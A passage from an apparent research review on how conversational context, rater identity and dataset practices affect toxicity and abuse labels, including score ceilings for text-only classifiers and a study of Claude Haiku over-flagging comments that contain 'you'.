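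Menini and colleagues also report that raters called 12 percent of tweets abusive after reading one earlier tweet and 6 percent after reading six or more. However, when raters saw the tweets alone, they also called fewer of the ones from long threads abusive, 14 percent compared with 20 percent for those with one earlier tweet. With context, the share fell by about eight percentage points in both groups, so there is little sign that reading six earlier tweets changes more labels than reading one.

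### Different raters, different labels

A label can also depend on who assigns it. Pavlopoulos and colleagues drew both of their Wikipedia samples at random, yet raters without context called 4.4 percent of the comments toxic in the small sample and 0.6 percent in the large one. They found 11 toxic comments among the 250 in the small sample, where a rate of 0.6 percent would give one or two. The comments in the small sample were shorter on average. The raters also came from different pools, with 23 people for the small sample and 286 for the large one. Whatever the cause, this sevenfold difference between two groups without context is larger than the effect of context in either experiment.

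Menini and colleagues controlled for this better than the others by using the same instructions and the same pool of workers in both rounds. This was necessary because changing the workers and instructions had about two thirds as much effect as adding the context. The Founta team's raters, who also saw tweets alone, had labelled 1,931 of the same 8,018 tweets abusive or hateful. The number fell to 1,472 with new workers and instructions, and then to 800 with the earlier tweets in view.

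The tweets were also a biased sample. By the time Menini and colleagues collected the conversations, about 61 percent of the Founta collection's abusive tweets had disappeared, compared with 45 percent of the others. Twitter had suspended some accounts, and some users had deleted their posts. If the worst abuse was the most likely to disappear, the abusive-looking tweets that remained would include an unusually large share of friendly swearing, which context can show to be harmless.

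Even the same pool of workers will not give identical answers twice. One member of Anuchitanukul's team read all 1,070 tweets with changed labels and judged that context was needed in 55 percent of cases. In 21 percent, the raters had made a mistake when they saw the tweet alone, and in 10 percent they had made one when they saw it with context. The other 14 percent were unclear either way, so the choice of label was arbitrary. These are one person's judgements, and that person knew the labels had changed. If they are right, about 7 percent of the 8,018 tweets depended on context, roughly half the share whose labels changed.

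The news comments are the hardest to interpret. In their 2026 reanalysis, Yue and Vance found that the original raters called 7.2 percent of the replies toxic, while raters who saw the parent comment called only 1.2 percent toxic. Context may not explain the whole gap, because the second group consisted of different people, whom Xenos and colleagues had selected for high accuracy and recruited in seven English-speaking countries. The six-point gap is also larger than the 5.3 percent of labels that changed in Xenos and colleagues' own analysis, so the two analyses must have turned votes into labels differently or used slightly different samples.

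The number of raters also matters. Xenos and colleagues give ten original raters per comment, whereas Yue and Vance count only four for about two thirds of the comments in the full collection. They call a comment toxic if at least half of its raters do, so a comment with four raters needs two votes and a comment with five needs three. Suppose every rater has a 10 percent chance of calling any comment toxic, whether or not they see the parent comment. Groups of four would then label 5.2 percent of comments toxic, and groups of five only 0.9 percent. Real comments vary in how toxic they seem, so this example doesn't estimate what happened, but it shows that the share labelled toxic can fall a lot even if seeing the parent comment changes nobody's judgment.

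The same problem affects the finding that 24.3 percent of scores fell and 9.6 percent rose. A score is the share of raters who found the comment toxic. If one of ten raters did, the score is 0.1. A group of five can only produce multiples of 0.2, so the second score has to differ.

A cleaner experiment would divide one pool of raters at random and have equal numbers label each message with and without its conversation. Another group would repeat the text-only task, to measure how many labels change between groups shown the same text. None of these studies includes such a control. Their examples leave little doubt that context matters for some messages, but the percentages are rough.

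### Few messages, but many of the offensive ones

Taken at face value, Xenos and colleagues' figures mean that 94.7 percent of news comments keep their label when raters see the parent. This limits what a classifier can gain from it. Suppose that a text-only classifier is right about half of the 5.3 percent of comments that are sensitive to context, and that adding the parent raises its accuracy on them to 80 percent. Its total accuracy then rises by

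0.053 × (0.80 − 0.50) = 0.016

or 1.6 percentage points. On a test set of 1,000 comments, that is 16 more correct answers. If the longer input also makes the classifier 1.7 points less accurate on all the other comments, the gain disappears.

Accuracy understates the problem because most messages are harmless with or without context. We can illustrate this by taking a hypothetical classifier that perfectly reproduces the out-of-context labels and scoring it against the in-context labels of the same messages.

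| | Wikipedia comments | Tweets |
|---|---:|---:|
| Accuracy | 95% | 87% |
| Precision | 64% | 41% |
| Recall | 44% | 75% |
| F1 | 0.52 | 0.53 |

On Wikipedia, only one comment in 20 changed its label, but those comments included nine of the 16 that raters called toxic in context. On Twitter, most of the tweets flagged by this hypothetical classifier would be false alarms. Some of the disagreement is noise between raters, so a real classifier may not be this inaccurate. Still, the Wikipedia comments support only the claim that most messages keep their label, not that most offensive messages do.

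### Classifiers that receive the parent comment

Most published gains are as small as the arithmetic predicts. Pavlopoulos and colleagues trained several classifiers with and without the parent comment and tested them against in-context labels. They measured AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen toxic comment higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 50 percent. BERT reached 75.9 percent without the parent comment and 73.3 to 74.6 percent in the versions that received it. Perspective rose from 79.3 to 81.9 percent when the researchers added the parent's text to the comment, but the difference was not statistically significant.

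This experiment could easily have missed a moderate improvement. Only 151 of the 10,000 comments with in-context labels were toxic, so each test contained only about 30, and perhaps half of those depended on the parent comment. Xenos and colleagues later tried the same method with Perspective on news comments. Adding the parent comment did not visibly change the average error across the whole collection, but it clearly reduced the error on comments whose scores differed by at least 0.2 between the two groups of raters. Because such comments are rare, the team also trained a model to find more of them.

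Menini and colleagues tested BERT with and without the earlier tweets in a conversation, but scored the two versions against different labels. BERT had a macro F1 of 0.893 on single tweets, scored against out-of-context labels, and only about 0.76 when it also received the earlier tweets and was scored against in-context labels. On the abusive class alone, F1 fell from 0.83 to between 0.55 and 0.57. The drop remained when they gave both versions equal numbers of abusive and non-abusive tweets. The out-of-context labels were easier to predict because raters had largely relied on swear words, which a classifier can also look for. The result is good evidence that high scores on single-tweet benchmarks are too optimistic, but it does not show whether the earlier tweets helped or hindered BERT.

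Answering that question requires comparing classifiers with and without context on the same labels. Anuchitanukul and colleagues did this after correcting or removing some of the doubtful tweets.

| F1 on the toxic class | Text only | Text and context joined | Best design with separate context |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tweets, all | 0.403 | 0.383 | 0.413 |
| Tweets whose label changed | 0.194 | 0.195 | 0.220 |
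| Reddit posts, all | 0.511 | 0.478 | 0.525 |
| Reddit posts where raters needed context | 0.562 | 0.550 | 0.681 |

Joining the conversation to the message made the results worse on three of the four tests. One reason is that BERT accepts a limited amount of text, so part of the input can be cut off when the conversation is long. Designs that processed the context separately did a little better than models that used only the message.

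The improvement was large only on the last test. All of its posts are abusive, so precision is always perfect, and the rise in F1 comes from recall, which went from 39 to 52 percent. The best design differs from test to test, and choosing it afterwards overstates the method's benefit. On the Reddit posts, however, the same design scored best both times, so its higher recall did not come merely from flagging everything. On four other collections, the best gain was below 0.02.

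Anuchitanukul and colleagues also used a language model to write artificial conversations that made harmless tweets toxic. Adding these to the real training data raised F1 from 0.220 to 0.264 on the tweets whose label had changed, and from 0.413 to 0.425 on all tweets. A model trained only on artificial examples reached 0.449 on the changed tweets but 0.237 on all tweets. Its training data contained only cases in which context reverses the label, which are uncommon in real data.

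Dilution cannot fully explain the small gains. In Yu and colleagues' Reddit data, 38.3 percent of labels changed, so raising accuracy on those replies from 50 to 80 percent would raise total accuracy by more than 11 points. Adding the parent to RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, raised average F1 by only three points, from 0.58 to 0.61. With additional training data, adding the parent raised it from 0.61 to 0.64. About half of the mistakes that the parent corrected were on replies that lacked the necessary information on their own, and 19 percent involved sarcasm or irony. The best model still made errors on negation and rhetorical questions, so it often failed to use information it had.

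A more recent comparison suggests the same. Dencker, Karg and Enevoldsen (2026), in *Joint Detection of Constructive Speech, Hate Speech and Agreement in Online Conversations*, trained four multilingual models on 7,388 English and Danish pairs of a message and its reply. The best model's average F1 across three tasks was 82.0 percent with the parent message and 81.6 percent without it. For hate speech alone, its F1 was 86 percent either way. Another model scored two points lower with the parent message.

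One of the three tasks was to decide whether the reply agreed with its parent. Adding the parent raised the best model's F1 only from 0.71 to 0.72, although a model without it should be at a severe disadvantage. Many replies probably reveal their stance in words such as "exactly" or "nonsense". Small models trained on a few thousand pairs are also likely to learn to use such words and make little use of the parent. All the trained models in these comparisons are small by current standards. A large language model can process a much longer conversation, though Yue and Vance found that Claude Haiku still treated "you" as a sign of toxicity when it was given the parent comment.

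The parent comment may also be the wrong context. *Detecting Online Hate Speech Using Context Aware Models* (Gao and Huang, 2017) discusses a Fox News comment that says "no work, no beer" in misspelled Spanish. It appeared under an article about work requirements for food stamp recipients, and it implies that Latino immigrants abuse the programme. A classifier given only an earlier comment might be unable to detect this implication, whereas the headline would be enough.

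### Counterspeech and quoted hate

Counterspeech is especially vulnerable to a text-only judgement because it often repeats the words it opposes or attacks the person who wrote them. Yu and colleagues' raters recognised many replies as counterspeech when they saw the parent. Of these same replies, the raters who saw only the text called 18.7 percent hate and 55.1 percent neutral, and recognised just 26.2 percent as counterspeech. (The paper's discussion reads these changes in the wrong direction, but its table is unambiguous.)

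In one exchange, a commenter complained that the women they dealt with at work were stupid and full of hate, and someone replied that maybe the commenter was an asshole. The reply looked like hate on its own but like counterspeech when read after the complaint. It is an insult either way, so a newspaper that bans insults could remove it regardless of context. The conversation matters more to a site that wants to find hate speech, or to punish the person who started the quarrel more severely than the one who objected.

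Other counterspeech makes its purpose clear in the text, and classifiers still misclassify it. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, tested several systems on hateful statements and on expert-written replies to them. A typical reply begins "The charge that Jews are born greedy arises from medieval stereotypes". Perspective's toxicity score flagged 20 percent of the replies and missed 37 percent of the hateful statements. GPT-4 called 8.9 percent of the replies hateful and missed 20 percent of the hateful statements.

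GPT-4 wrongly flagged 29 percent of the replies that contained quotation marks and 7 percent of those that did not, even though quotation marks ought to make such replies easier to recognise. Only a handful of replies had quotation marks, so the difference could be chance, but replies to misinformation showed the same pattern (25 percent with quotation marks and 10 percent without). Gligorić and colleagues suggest that people who quote word for word tend to repeat harsher language. The rate also differed by target group, at 12 percent for replies to hatred of Jews and only about 1 percent for replies to hatred of women.

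A better prompt removed most of these errors. It included an explanation of the difference between using and mentioning hateful words, some examples, and an instruction to reason step by step. The share of counterspeech that GPT-4 called hateful fell from 8.9 to 1.6 percent, while the share of hateful statements it caught fell only from 80 to 78 percent. GPT-4 did this without seeing the message each reply answered. So some mistakes that people blame on missing context are failures to understand the text, and newer models may make fewer of them. Carefully written expert replies are also easier to recognise than sarcastic one-liners on Reddit.

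A classifier that allows quoted hate can also let real abuse through. Gligorić and colleagues warn that people can hide their real intention behind a quotation, and that some use counterspeech to harass opponents. Someone who wants to post a slur could write "I can't believe people still say" in front of it. A platform can partly check for this by looking up whether anybody in the thread wrote the words that the reply claims to oppose.

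## What datasets record and whose judgement they store

A platform stores the thread, so it can check a quotation against it. A researcher who downloads a dataset of offensive language usually gets only one message and a label per row, without the author, the addressee, any surrounding conversation or any disagreement about the label. Dataset builders lose this information at several stages.

| Stage | Common practice | What gets lost |
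|---|---|---|
| Selection | Search for keywords | Neighbouring messages, and offence that uses none of the keywords |
| Cleaning | Remove names and profiles | Who is speaking to whom |
| Labelling | Show raters the message alone | The thread and the setting |
| Merging | Keep the majority's label | Other readings, and who held them |
| Publication | Release only the text, or only message identifiers | Links to the thread or, after deletions, the message itself |

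The losses begin with keyword searches, which dataset builders use because abuse is rare. Vidgen, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Introducing CAD*, estimate that perhaps 0.1 percent of English-language social media posts are abusive. At that rate, finding 5,000 abusive posts would require labelling about five million random ones. Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025), in *Web(er) of Hate*, reviewed 135 datasets in 36 languages and found that the builders of 73 had searched for keywords or hashtags.

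A search for a slur returns only the messages that contain it, so the dataset's builder has to fetch the earlier messages in the conversation separately. Balayn and colleagues add that keyword sampling trains a classifier to equate offensive language with certain words, and that it misses hostility expressed in coded language. Such a dataset would probably never include the remark about lowering standards to hire more women.

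### Ten datasets in 2020 and 135 in 2025

Pavlopoulos and colleagues listed the ten public datasets of toxic language that they knew of in 2020. The next table groups the five collections of tweets.

| Collection | Messages | Context shown to raters | Context published |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Civil Comments (news sites) | 2,000,000 | None | None |
| Wikipedia discussion pages | 223,549 | None | None |
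| Five collections of English or German tweets | 49,501 | None | None |
| Gazzetta.gr comments (Greek) | 1,600,000 | The thread | None |
| Aljazeera.net comments (Arabic) | 31,633 | Article title | Article title |
| Fox News comments | 1,528 | Article title and earlier comments | Article title |

Raters saw some context in three of the ten datasets, but only two of those three include any of it in their published files. The Greek labels came from professional moderators who were following the discussions, but the plain text of the comments is not available. Excluding the Greek dataset, raters saw context for about 1.4 percent of the messages. The Fox News comments came from only ten articles, and most had a single rater. The published files also lacked the information needed to match replies to their parent comments. Researchers therefore could not use any of the ten datasets to train a classifier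 on messages together with the comments they answered.

The review by Wang and colleagues covers many more datasets but does not compare them by whether raters saw a conversation, so it cannot update the figure of three in ten. *Graphically Speaking* (2025) provides a partial update by calling the Contextual Abuse Dataset, the subject of *Introducing CAD*, the only high-quality dataset of abusive language whose raters saw full threads.

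That description depends on what counts as high quality, because other dataset builders have also shown raters the conversation. Vance uses a collection by Qian and colleagues from Reddit and Gab, a lightly moderated social network. Qian and colleagues found the conversations with hate keywords and had raters read each one in full. For *Abusive Language Detection in Heterogeneous Contexts* (2021), 17 psychology students labelled comments with the preceding ones in view and settled their disagreements by discussion. *Dialogues of Dissent* (2025) contains 720 tweets from 92 conversations, all found through words about Jews and Judaism. Raters have seen threads in several datasets since 2020, but these are a small part of the field.

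### Threads that disappear after publication

Twitter, now X, supplied five of the ten datasets in the 2020 inventory and 70 of the 135 in the later review. Its licence did not let others store the text of tweets outside the platform, so many dataset builders published only tweet identifiers. Users of these datasets had to request each tweet from Twitter and could not get those that had since disappeared. Menini and colleagues requested the tweets in the Founta collection in August and September 2019, about a year after its publication.

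| | Abusive or hateful | Other |
|---|---:|---:|
| Tweets in the original collection | 31,985 | 67,814 |
| Still available | 12,357 (38.6%) | 37,091 (54.7%) |
| Available with at least one earlier tweet | 1,931 (6.0%) | 6,087 (9.0%) |

Deletion explains only part of the drop to the last row. Many of the tweets probably started a conversation, and the counts do not separate these from replies whose parent tweet was no longer available. For tweets that started a conversation, the missing context is the speaker, the audience and the occasion.

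Deletions also reduced the share of abusive tweets, from 32 percent of the original collection to 25 percent of what remained. Two teams that use the same identifiers to download the tweets in different years will therefore train and test on different messages.

Wang and colleagues describe publishing post identifiers and publishing anonymised text as ways to protect users. With identifiers, a person who deletes a post also removes it from later copies of the dataset. Anonymised text stays in the dataset after the original is deleted, but nobody can look up who wrote it or what relationship the author had with the addressee.

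Even a dataset with rich context can have labels that ignore it. *Context Matters* (2025) uses 106,914 Twitter conversations and information about the accounts involved. Perspective generated the labels from the text alone, and people who checked some of them found reasonable agreement. A classifier trained on this dataset can use the conversation to predict Perspective's score, but it cannot learn from these labels when the conversation should change the judgement.

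### The setting that a rater imagines

A rater who sees "You are an idiot" without context has to imagine who said it. She will probably call it offensive if she pictures a stranger commenting on a news article, but she may not if she pictures her brother. In the formula y = f(x, C), the builder has removed the context C, and the rater replaces it with an assumed context C′. The dataset then stores f(x, C′) without recording C′. Many of the disagreements among Jurgens and colleagues' annotators arose this way.

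Majority voting hides these differences. Suppose 70 percent of raters imagine a quarrel when they see the phrase without context, although people use it as banter 70 times in 100. If each rater labels the phrase according to the setting they imagined, a majority of five randomly chosen raters will call it offensive 84 percent of the time, and a majority of eleven will do so 92 percent of the time. Adding raters makes the label more stable but no more accurate, since only 30 percent of uses are insults.

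Majority vote is nevertheless the most common way to merge labels. Wang and colleagues found it in 48 of the 135 datasets. Extra raters settled disputes in another 27, and meetings settled them in eight. In nine, the builders discarded messages on which raters disagreed. This makes a dataset look cleaner, but it may remove the cases in which context matters most, because messages that depend on an unstated setting are especially likely to divide raters.

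A dataset builder can also publish every vote. Users could then see from a three-to-two split that the text is ambiguous, whereas a majority label hides the difference between a split and a unanimous vote. They still could not tell from the votes which uses of the phrase were banter.

### How raters' beliefs and identities change labels

Raters can also disagree when they imagine the same setting. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, asked 641 people in the United States to rate 15 hand-picked posts. Five expressed prejudice against black people, five were in African American English, and five contained swearing not aimed at any group. The participants also answered questions about their politics and beliefs. The table gives correlations between these traits and the ratings.

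| Rater's trait | Racism seen in anti-black posts | Racism seen in African American English | Offence seen in swearing |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Racist beliefs | −0.57 | 0.09 | Not significant |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | 0.53 | Not significant | Not significant |
| Conservative politics | −0.44 | 0.08 (borderline) | 0.17 |
| Traditional values | −0.24 | Not significant | 0.25 |

The scale for racist beliefs measured resentment of racial minorities and denial that racial inequality exists. A correlation of −0.57 means that this trait accounts for about a third of the variation in ratings of how racist the anti-black posts were. The correlations for posts in African American English are tiny and account for less than 1 percent of the variation. Raters' race had less effect than their beliefs. Black participants rated the offensiveness of the anti-black posts at 3.85 out of 5 on average,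 and white participants rated it at 3.59. The two groups did not clearly differ on the posts in African American English.

Fifteen posts chosen as clear examples may produce larger differences than ordinary posts do, so Sap and colleagues had 173 people rate 571 posts from existing datasets, with six raters per post. Raters with more racist beliefs again gave anti-black posts lower ratings, though the link was weaker. This time, conservative raters found posts in African American English both more offensive and more racist than liberal raters did. Researchers usually build datasets in a similar way, so a majority label could depend on which people rate the post.

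*Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Rosen and colleagues, 2022) compared raters by identity on a much larger scale, using 25,500 news comments, two thirds of them chosen because they mentioned African Americans or LGBTQ people. Five African American raters, five LGBTQ raters and five who belonged to neither group judged each comment.

Averaged over all comments, toxicity ratings barely differed between African American raters, LGBTQ raters and raters from neither group. Raters from neither group had about 4 percent lower odds of giving a more toxic rating than LGBTQ raters, and they did not differ significantly from African American raters. The gap was larger for threats, where their odds were 29 percent lower than for African American raters and 18 percent lower than for LGBTQ raters.

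Small average differences can hide larger ones on particular comments. On about 12 percent of the comments, the average toxicity rating from African American or LGBTQ raters differed by at least one point on a four-point scale from the average among raters who belonged to neither group. The differences went in both directions, so they largely cancelled out in the overall averages. Of these comments, 71 percent mentioned an identity, compared with about half of those on which the averages matched.

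Some of the gaps must be due to chance, since two groups of five raters from the same population would also disagree sometimes. But Goyal and colleagues admitted only raters who had passed a test on labelling toxicity, which may have made the groups more alike than they are in the general public.

Newer studies find that raters' identity can matter but disagree on how much. In *ModelCitizens* (2025), outsiders rated content about Asian people as less toxic than members of the targeted group did, but rated content about black people, LGBTQ people and women as more toxic. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) identifies raters' ethnicity and gender as consistent sources of polarised labels, even in datasets with few raters from some groups.

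Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) reach a more cautious conclusion in *Who and What?*, which reanalyses four datasets. Their statistical model gives each rater a personal baseline, so that a few unusually strict people do not look like a difference between groups. In the two datasets they analysed in full, no rater trait had a clear effect by itself across all messages. Most of the clear effects came from the wording, though some traits mattered in combination with it. In one dataset, hateful words influenced older raters' labels more than younger raters'.

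The model is designed to push small and uncertain effects towards zero, so the analysis cannot rule out that identity makes a difference on average. The result fits Goyal and colleagues' finding that the differences are concentrated in certain comments. A builder cannot correct for raters' identity by adding a fixed amount to every score from one group, because the same group may be stricter about one message and more lenient about another.

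Users of most datasets cannot check for such effects. Wang and colleagues found no information about raters' demographics in 78 of the 135 datasets. Age and gender were each available for 33 datasets. Political leanings were available for only three, although raters' beliefs and politics had some of the strongest associations with the labels in Sap and colleagues' study.

### Raters' own views or a written rule

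A dataset builder has to decide whether to treat such disagreement between raters as information or as error. Röttger and colleagues set out two approaches in 2022. In the descriptive approach, raters give their own views, and the builder keeps the differences between them. In the prescriptive approach, raters apply a written rule, and the builder tries to remove those differences.

The descriptive approach, which records raters' own views, is useful for predicting whether a comment will upset people, because readers react without consulting a rule. It can also show that a message offends one group and amuses another. However, its results are only as representative as its raters, so it needs a large, varied pool and a record of who they are. A site also cannot easily defend removing a comment on the grounds that three out of five raters disliked it.

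A written rule suits a site that wants to enforce a policy. Raters can train on it, a supervisor can correct those who misread it, and users can read it and object to it. A single label per message makes sense here, since the rule is supposed to give one answer. But the rule reflects the judgement of whoever wrote it, and labels that follow it consistently may still be systematically unfair to a group that nobody consulted.

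Cercas Curry and colleagues object to treating racism and sexism as matters of personal opinion, because the descriptive approach gives a racist's view of racism the same weight as anyone else's. They recommend separate labels for hate and offence. But they doubt that written rules are enough, since no guideline can replace a lifetime of experience with the prejudice in question. They propose recruiting raters who have that experience and letting others say when they lack it, though they concede that finding suitable raters for every message is probably impossible.

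Neither approach supplies the missing context, although a rule can seem to because it raises agreement. Under the labelling instructions in *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (2024), a slur aimed at someone counts as hate speech whether or not that person belongs to the group it targets, so raters need to know nothing about the people talking. Suppose 100 messages direct a slur at somebody, 60 of them in attacks and 40 in greetings between members of the group. Raters who guess at the setting will often disagree. Raters who apply the rule will agree perfectly, because they will label all 100 as hate speech, but 40 of those labels will be wrong as a record of who attacked whom.

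A rule could instead exempt slurs used between members of the targeted group. To apply it, raters would need to know who was speaking to whom, but most datasets do not record this, so raters would have to guess from the message alone. Kiritchenko and colleagues likewise note that some accurate definitions of abuse need information about the author and the recipient.

### The Contextual Abuse Dataset

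Vidgen and colleagues avoided several of these losses when they built the Contextual Abuse Dataset. They took 1,394 discussion threads from 16 Reddit communities that were likely to contain abuse, instead of searching for keywords. Raters read each thread in order, so they judged every entry knowing what had come before it. The dataset has 26,550 entries, counting the titles and bodies of opening posts separately.

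After four weeks of training, twelve raters labelled the entries over 12 weeks, each working 10 to 20 hours a week. If all 12 worked throughout, they spent between 1,440 and 2,880 hours in total, or roughly three to six and a half minutes per entry. Two people labelled each entry independently, the team discussed every disagreement with an expert, and the expert then reviewed the whole dataset. The raters earned well above the living wage and could use a counselling service.

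Discussion helped with messages whose meaning depends on political culture as well as on the thread. The team concluded that people used "Orange man bad" to mock Donald Trump's critics, although the phrase looks like an attack on Trump. Even with training and full threads, annotators agreed only moderately before the discussions. Fleiss' kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa for more than two raters, was 0.58 overall and 0.27 for counterspeech.

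For each label other than "neutral", the team recorded whether it depended on earlier messages. Of the 5,190 abuse labels, 1,346 (26 percent) did, though *Graphically Speaking* gives the share as one third. Raters often needed the thread to work out whom "they" referred to, or to see that "Go do it!" encouraged somebody who had just threatened violence. BERT, trained on the text alone, found 60 percent of the abuse against identity groups that raters could recognise from the entry itself, but only 25 percent of the abuse that required the thread.

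The 26 percent covers only messages that were abusive in context. The dataset records when context revealed abuse, but not when it showed that a message was harmless. A joke between friends that sounds like an insult is simply labelled "neutral". Neutral entries make up about 80 percent of the dataset, and nobody can tell how many of them would have looked abusive without the thread.

The dataset also has little information about the people in the threads. Vidgen and colleagues deliberately did not look at users' profiles, and they could only assume the intended audience was the other members of the community. Of the 11 raters who described themselves, eight were white and seven were British. The raters had far more context than most raters do, but they still had to imagine who was speaking.

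### Reasons to leave context out

Vidgen and colleagues had a good reason not to open the profiles. Reddit users often choose pseudonyms to stay anonymous, and a file combining their posts with their personal details would make them easier to identify. Threads raise a similar problem because they contain messages by people who did nothing offensive and may not expect to appear in a dataset about abuse. Platform terms can also prevent dataset builders from publishing the context, as Twitter's licence did.

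Cost is another reason. Song, Ryu and colleagues explain in *A Large-scale Comprehensive Abusiveness Detection Dataset with Multifaceted Labels from Reddit* that combining detailed labels with context requires far more annotation work. If reading the thread takes a rater five times as long as reading the message, a budget that covers 25,000 labels without context covers only 5,000 with it. The smaller dataset may contain too few examples of rare kinds of abuse to train a classifier. Raters also have to read more abuse for each label.

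Pavlopoulos and colleagues also had difficulty labelling the same comments with and without context, because the two groups of workers could not overlap. This left about 20 people in each group and made the work very slow. For their larger collection, they had different comments labelled in each condition. This gave them hundreds of workers, but they could no longer count how many comments changed label. Showing raters context also does not guarantee that they will use it, since workers in earlier trials had ignored the longer threads.

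These reasons apply more strongly to some kinds of context than to others. A parent comment is easy to store and takes seconds to read. A dataset builder can record whether two users follow each other as a single yes or no, and can publish that without their names. But the builder has to save this information when collecting the message, as Radfar and colleagues did on Twitter, because the users may later unfollow each other or delete their accounts.

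## What agreement with reference labels can and cannot show

If a dataset's builder did not save the context, a test on that dataset compares the classifier with raters who had no more information than it did. High agreement then shows that the classifier reproduces those raters' judgements. Arithmetic partly determines how much these judgements can differ from ones made by raters who see the conversation.

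### The ceiling on a perfect score

Let f be the classifier's prediction for a message, Z the out-of-context label and T the in-context label, each either "offensive" or "inoffensive". Let d be the share of messages on which Z and T differ. On all other messages the two labels are the same, so f matches both or neither. Accuracy against Z and accuracy against T can therefore differ by at most d:

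|P(f = Z) − P(f = T)| ≤ d

When Z and T differ, f must match one of them, because there are only two labels. If it matches Z in a share a of these cases, its accuracy against Z exceeds its accuracy against T by d(2a − 1). This gap is d if f always matches Z and zero if it matches each label equally often. Text-only classifiers trained on out-of-context labels will usually match Z, because their training labels came from people who were judging the same wording.

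In the study by Menini and colleagues, raters called 1,472 of 8,018 tweets abusive when they saw each tweet alone and 800 when they could read the earlier ones, so at least 672 labels differ. Suppose a system reproduces every out-of-context label. In the most favourable case for the system, exactly 672 labels changed with context, all from abusive to not abusive. Its scores against the in-context labels would then be as follows.

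| Measure | Calculation | Highest possible score |
|---|---|---:|
| Accuracy | 1 − 672 / 8,018 | 92% |
| Precision | 800 / 1,472 | 54% |
| F1 | 2 × 800 / (1,472 + 800) | 0.70 |

On the usual benchmark, the same system would score 100 percent on all three measures. A program that never flags anything would be 90 percent accurate against the in-context labels, only two points below the system. The system's true maximum scores are even lower, because context also made some tweets look worse. Counting all 1,070 changed labels lowers its accuracy to 87 percent, below that of the program that flags nothing.

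Real classifiers also make mistakes against Z. If a classifier's error rate against the out-of-context labels is e, its error rate against the in-context labels must lie between |d − e| and d + e. Menini and colleagues' BERT model, trained and tested on single tweets, had an error rate of about 6 percent (calculated from its published recall on each class). With d at 13 percent, its accuracy against the in-context labels could be from about 80 to 93 percent, and its benchmark score of 94 percent can't be used to narrow that range.

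The ceiling is much lower for the news comments that Xenos and colleagues relabelled, where the toxic share was 7.2 percent without the parent comment and 1.2 percent with it. A classifier that reproduced the original labels perfectly would have a precision of at most 17 percent against the new ones, although its accuracy could reach 94 percent. The change of raters may account for part of the difference between the two sets of labels.

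### Whether the in-context label is the better one

The inequality is symmetric in Z and T, so calling the results ceilings assumes that T is the better standard. The main argument for this is that T's raters knew more about the same event. But a label based on the words alone may be better for a children's site that bans swearing in all circumstances. T's raters also had to guess who was speaking, and some of the conversations they read had gaps where tweets had been deleted.

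Some labels would change even without added context, because raters are inconsistent. Menini and colleagues used three raters per tweet, and in the round with context any two of them agreed 85.6 percent of the time. Relabelling every tweet under the same conditions with three new raters from the same pool would change about 3.4 percent of the majority labels if all tweets were equally hard to judge, and about 14.4 percent if all the disagreement came from tweets on which the pool was evenly split. The 13.3 percent that changed when context was added is within this range, so the agreement figure alone is not enough to rule out that chance produced most of the individual changes.

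Chance is a weaker explanation for the drop in the total number of abusive labels from 1,472 to 800, because random inconsistency adds about as many of these labels as it removes. The ceilings in the table use only these totals, so they are more reliable than the lower ceilings based on all 1,070 changes. They could still be wrong if the workers' labeling habits changed in the three months between the two rounds.

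### Claude Haiku and the word "you"

The ceiling depends on how many labels differ, but researchers who use a classifier to study conversations also need to know which messages it mislabels. *"You" Is Not Toxic*, by Yue and Vance, tests whether using LLM labels gives the right answer to a common research question: do comments become more toxic further down a thread? The paper uses 1.25 million news comments from 270,967 reply threads. The comment that starts a thread has a reply depth of 0, a reply to it has a depth of 1, and so on.

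| | Crowd raters | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Share of comments called toxic | 7.6% | 22% |
| Non-toxic comments flagged, with no "you" | 5.9% | 12.1% |
| Non-toxic comments flagged, with four or more | 10.0% | 50.9% |
| Change in toxic share per reply level | −0.12 points | +0.93 points |

(The crowd's figures in the second and third rows are for one rater judged against the majority of the others. "You" includes "your", "yourself" and similar words.)

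Haiku labeled "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you". Such mistakes become more frequent deeper in a thread because replies address somebody. Among comments the crowd labeled non-toxic, 23 percent of those at the top of a thread contained a second-person word, compared with 61 percent of those six or more replies down. By Haiku's labels, toxicity rises 4.7 percentage points by the fifth level, so someone relying on them would conclude that discussions escalate. By the crowd's labels, toxicity falls 0.6 points over the same levels.

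When Yue and Vance compared only comments with the same number of second-person words, the rise in Haiku's false positives disappeared. But comments that say "you" may differ in other ways too, such as containing disagreement more often, so Yue and Vance took a 5 percent sample and changed "you" to "they" in all 24,116 comments that contained it. This removed two thirds of the rise. Changing "they" to "you" made Haiku flag more harmless comments. No human judged the edited comments, so these results depend on assuming that the edits did not change how toxic the comments were.

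Giving Haiku the parent comment made the error worse, even though the parent shows that "you" is the person being answered. Among replies, the difference between Haiku's trend and the crowd's grew from 1.29 to 1.59 points per level. Changing the pronouns in both comments then removed only a quarter of the difference, so Haiku was reacting to more than the word itself. The error also grew when the prompt explained that addressing someone is not toxic in itself, and when the model was allowed to reason at length before answering.

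Haiku might have been detecting real hostility that the raters had missed. Yue and Vance checked this on comments that no rater had voted toxic or marked as containing an insult, threat or similar fault. Haiku still flagged 8.3 percent of those without a "you" and 42.9 percent of those with four or more. It seems unlikely that every rater missed hostility in so many of the latter.

Even with their flag rates matched to the crowd's, all seven language models in the study were 3.3 to 5.1 times as likely to flag a harmless comment with at least four second-person words as one with none. Haiku was also too likely to flag text containing "you" on Reddit, Gab and Wikipedia discussion pages, but not in conversations between people and chatbots.

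Most labels for the news comments were assigned without context, so a labeler that correctly recognised an insult from the parent comment would be marked wrong. The best check is the set of 9,903 replies whose second group of raters saw the parent. Toxicity fell by 0.13 points per level according to their labels, but rose by 1.92 according to Haiku, which also saw the parent. The Contextual Abuse Dataset provides another check because its raters read whole Reddit threads. When asked about abuse, Haiku flagged comments that those raters considered non-abusive 5.4 points more often if the comments contained "you". The bias is therefore unlikely to come from missing context in the labels, although none of these raters knew the relationship between the speakers.

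### Why high agreement can hide a false trend

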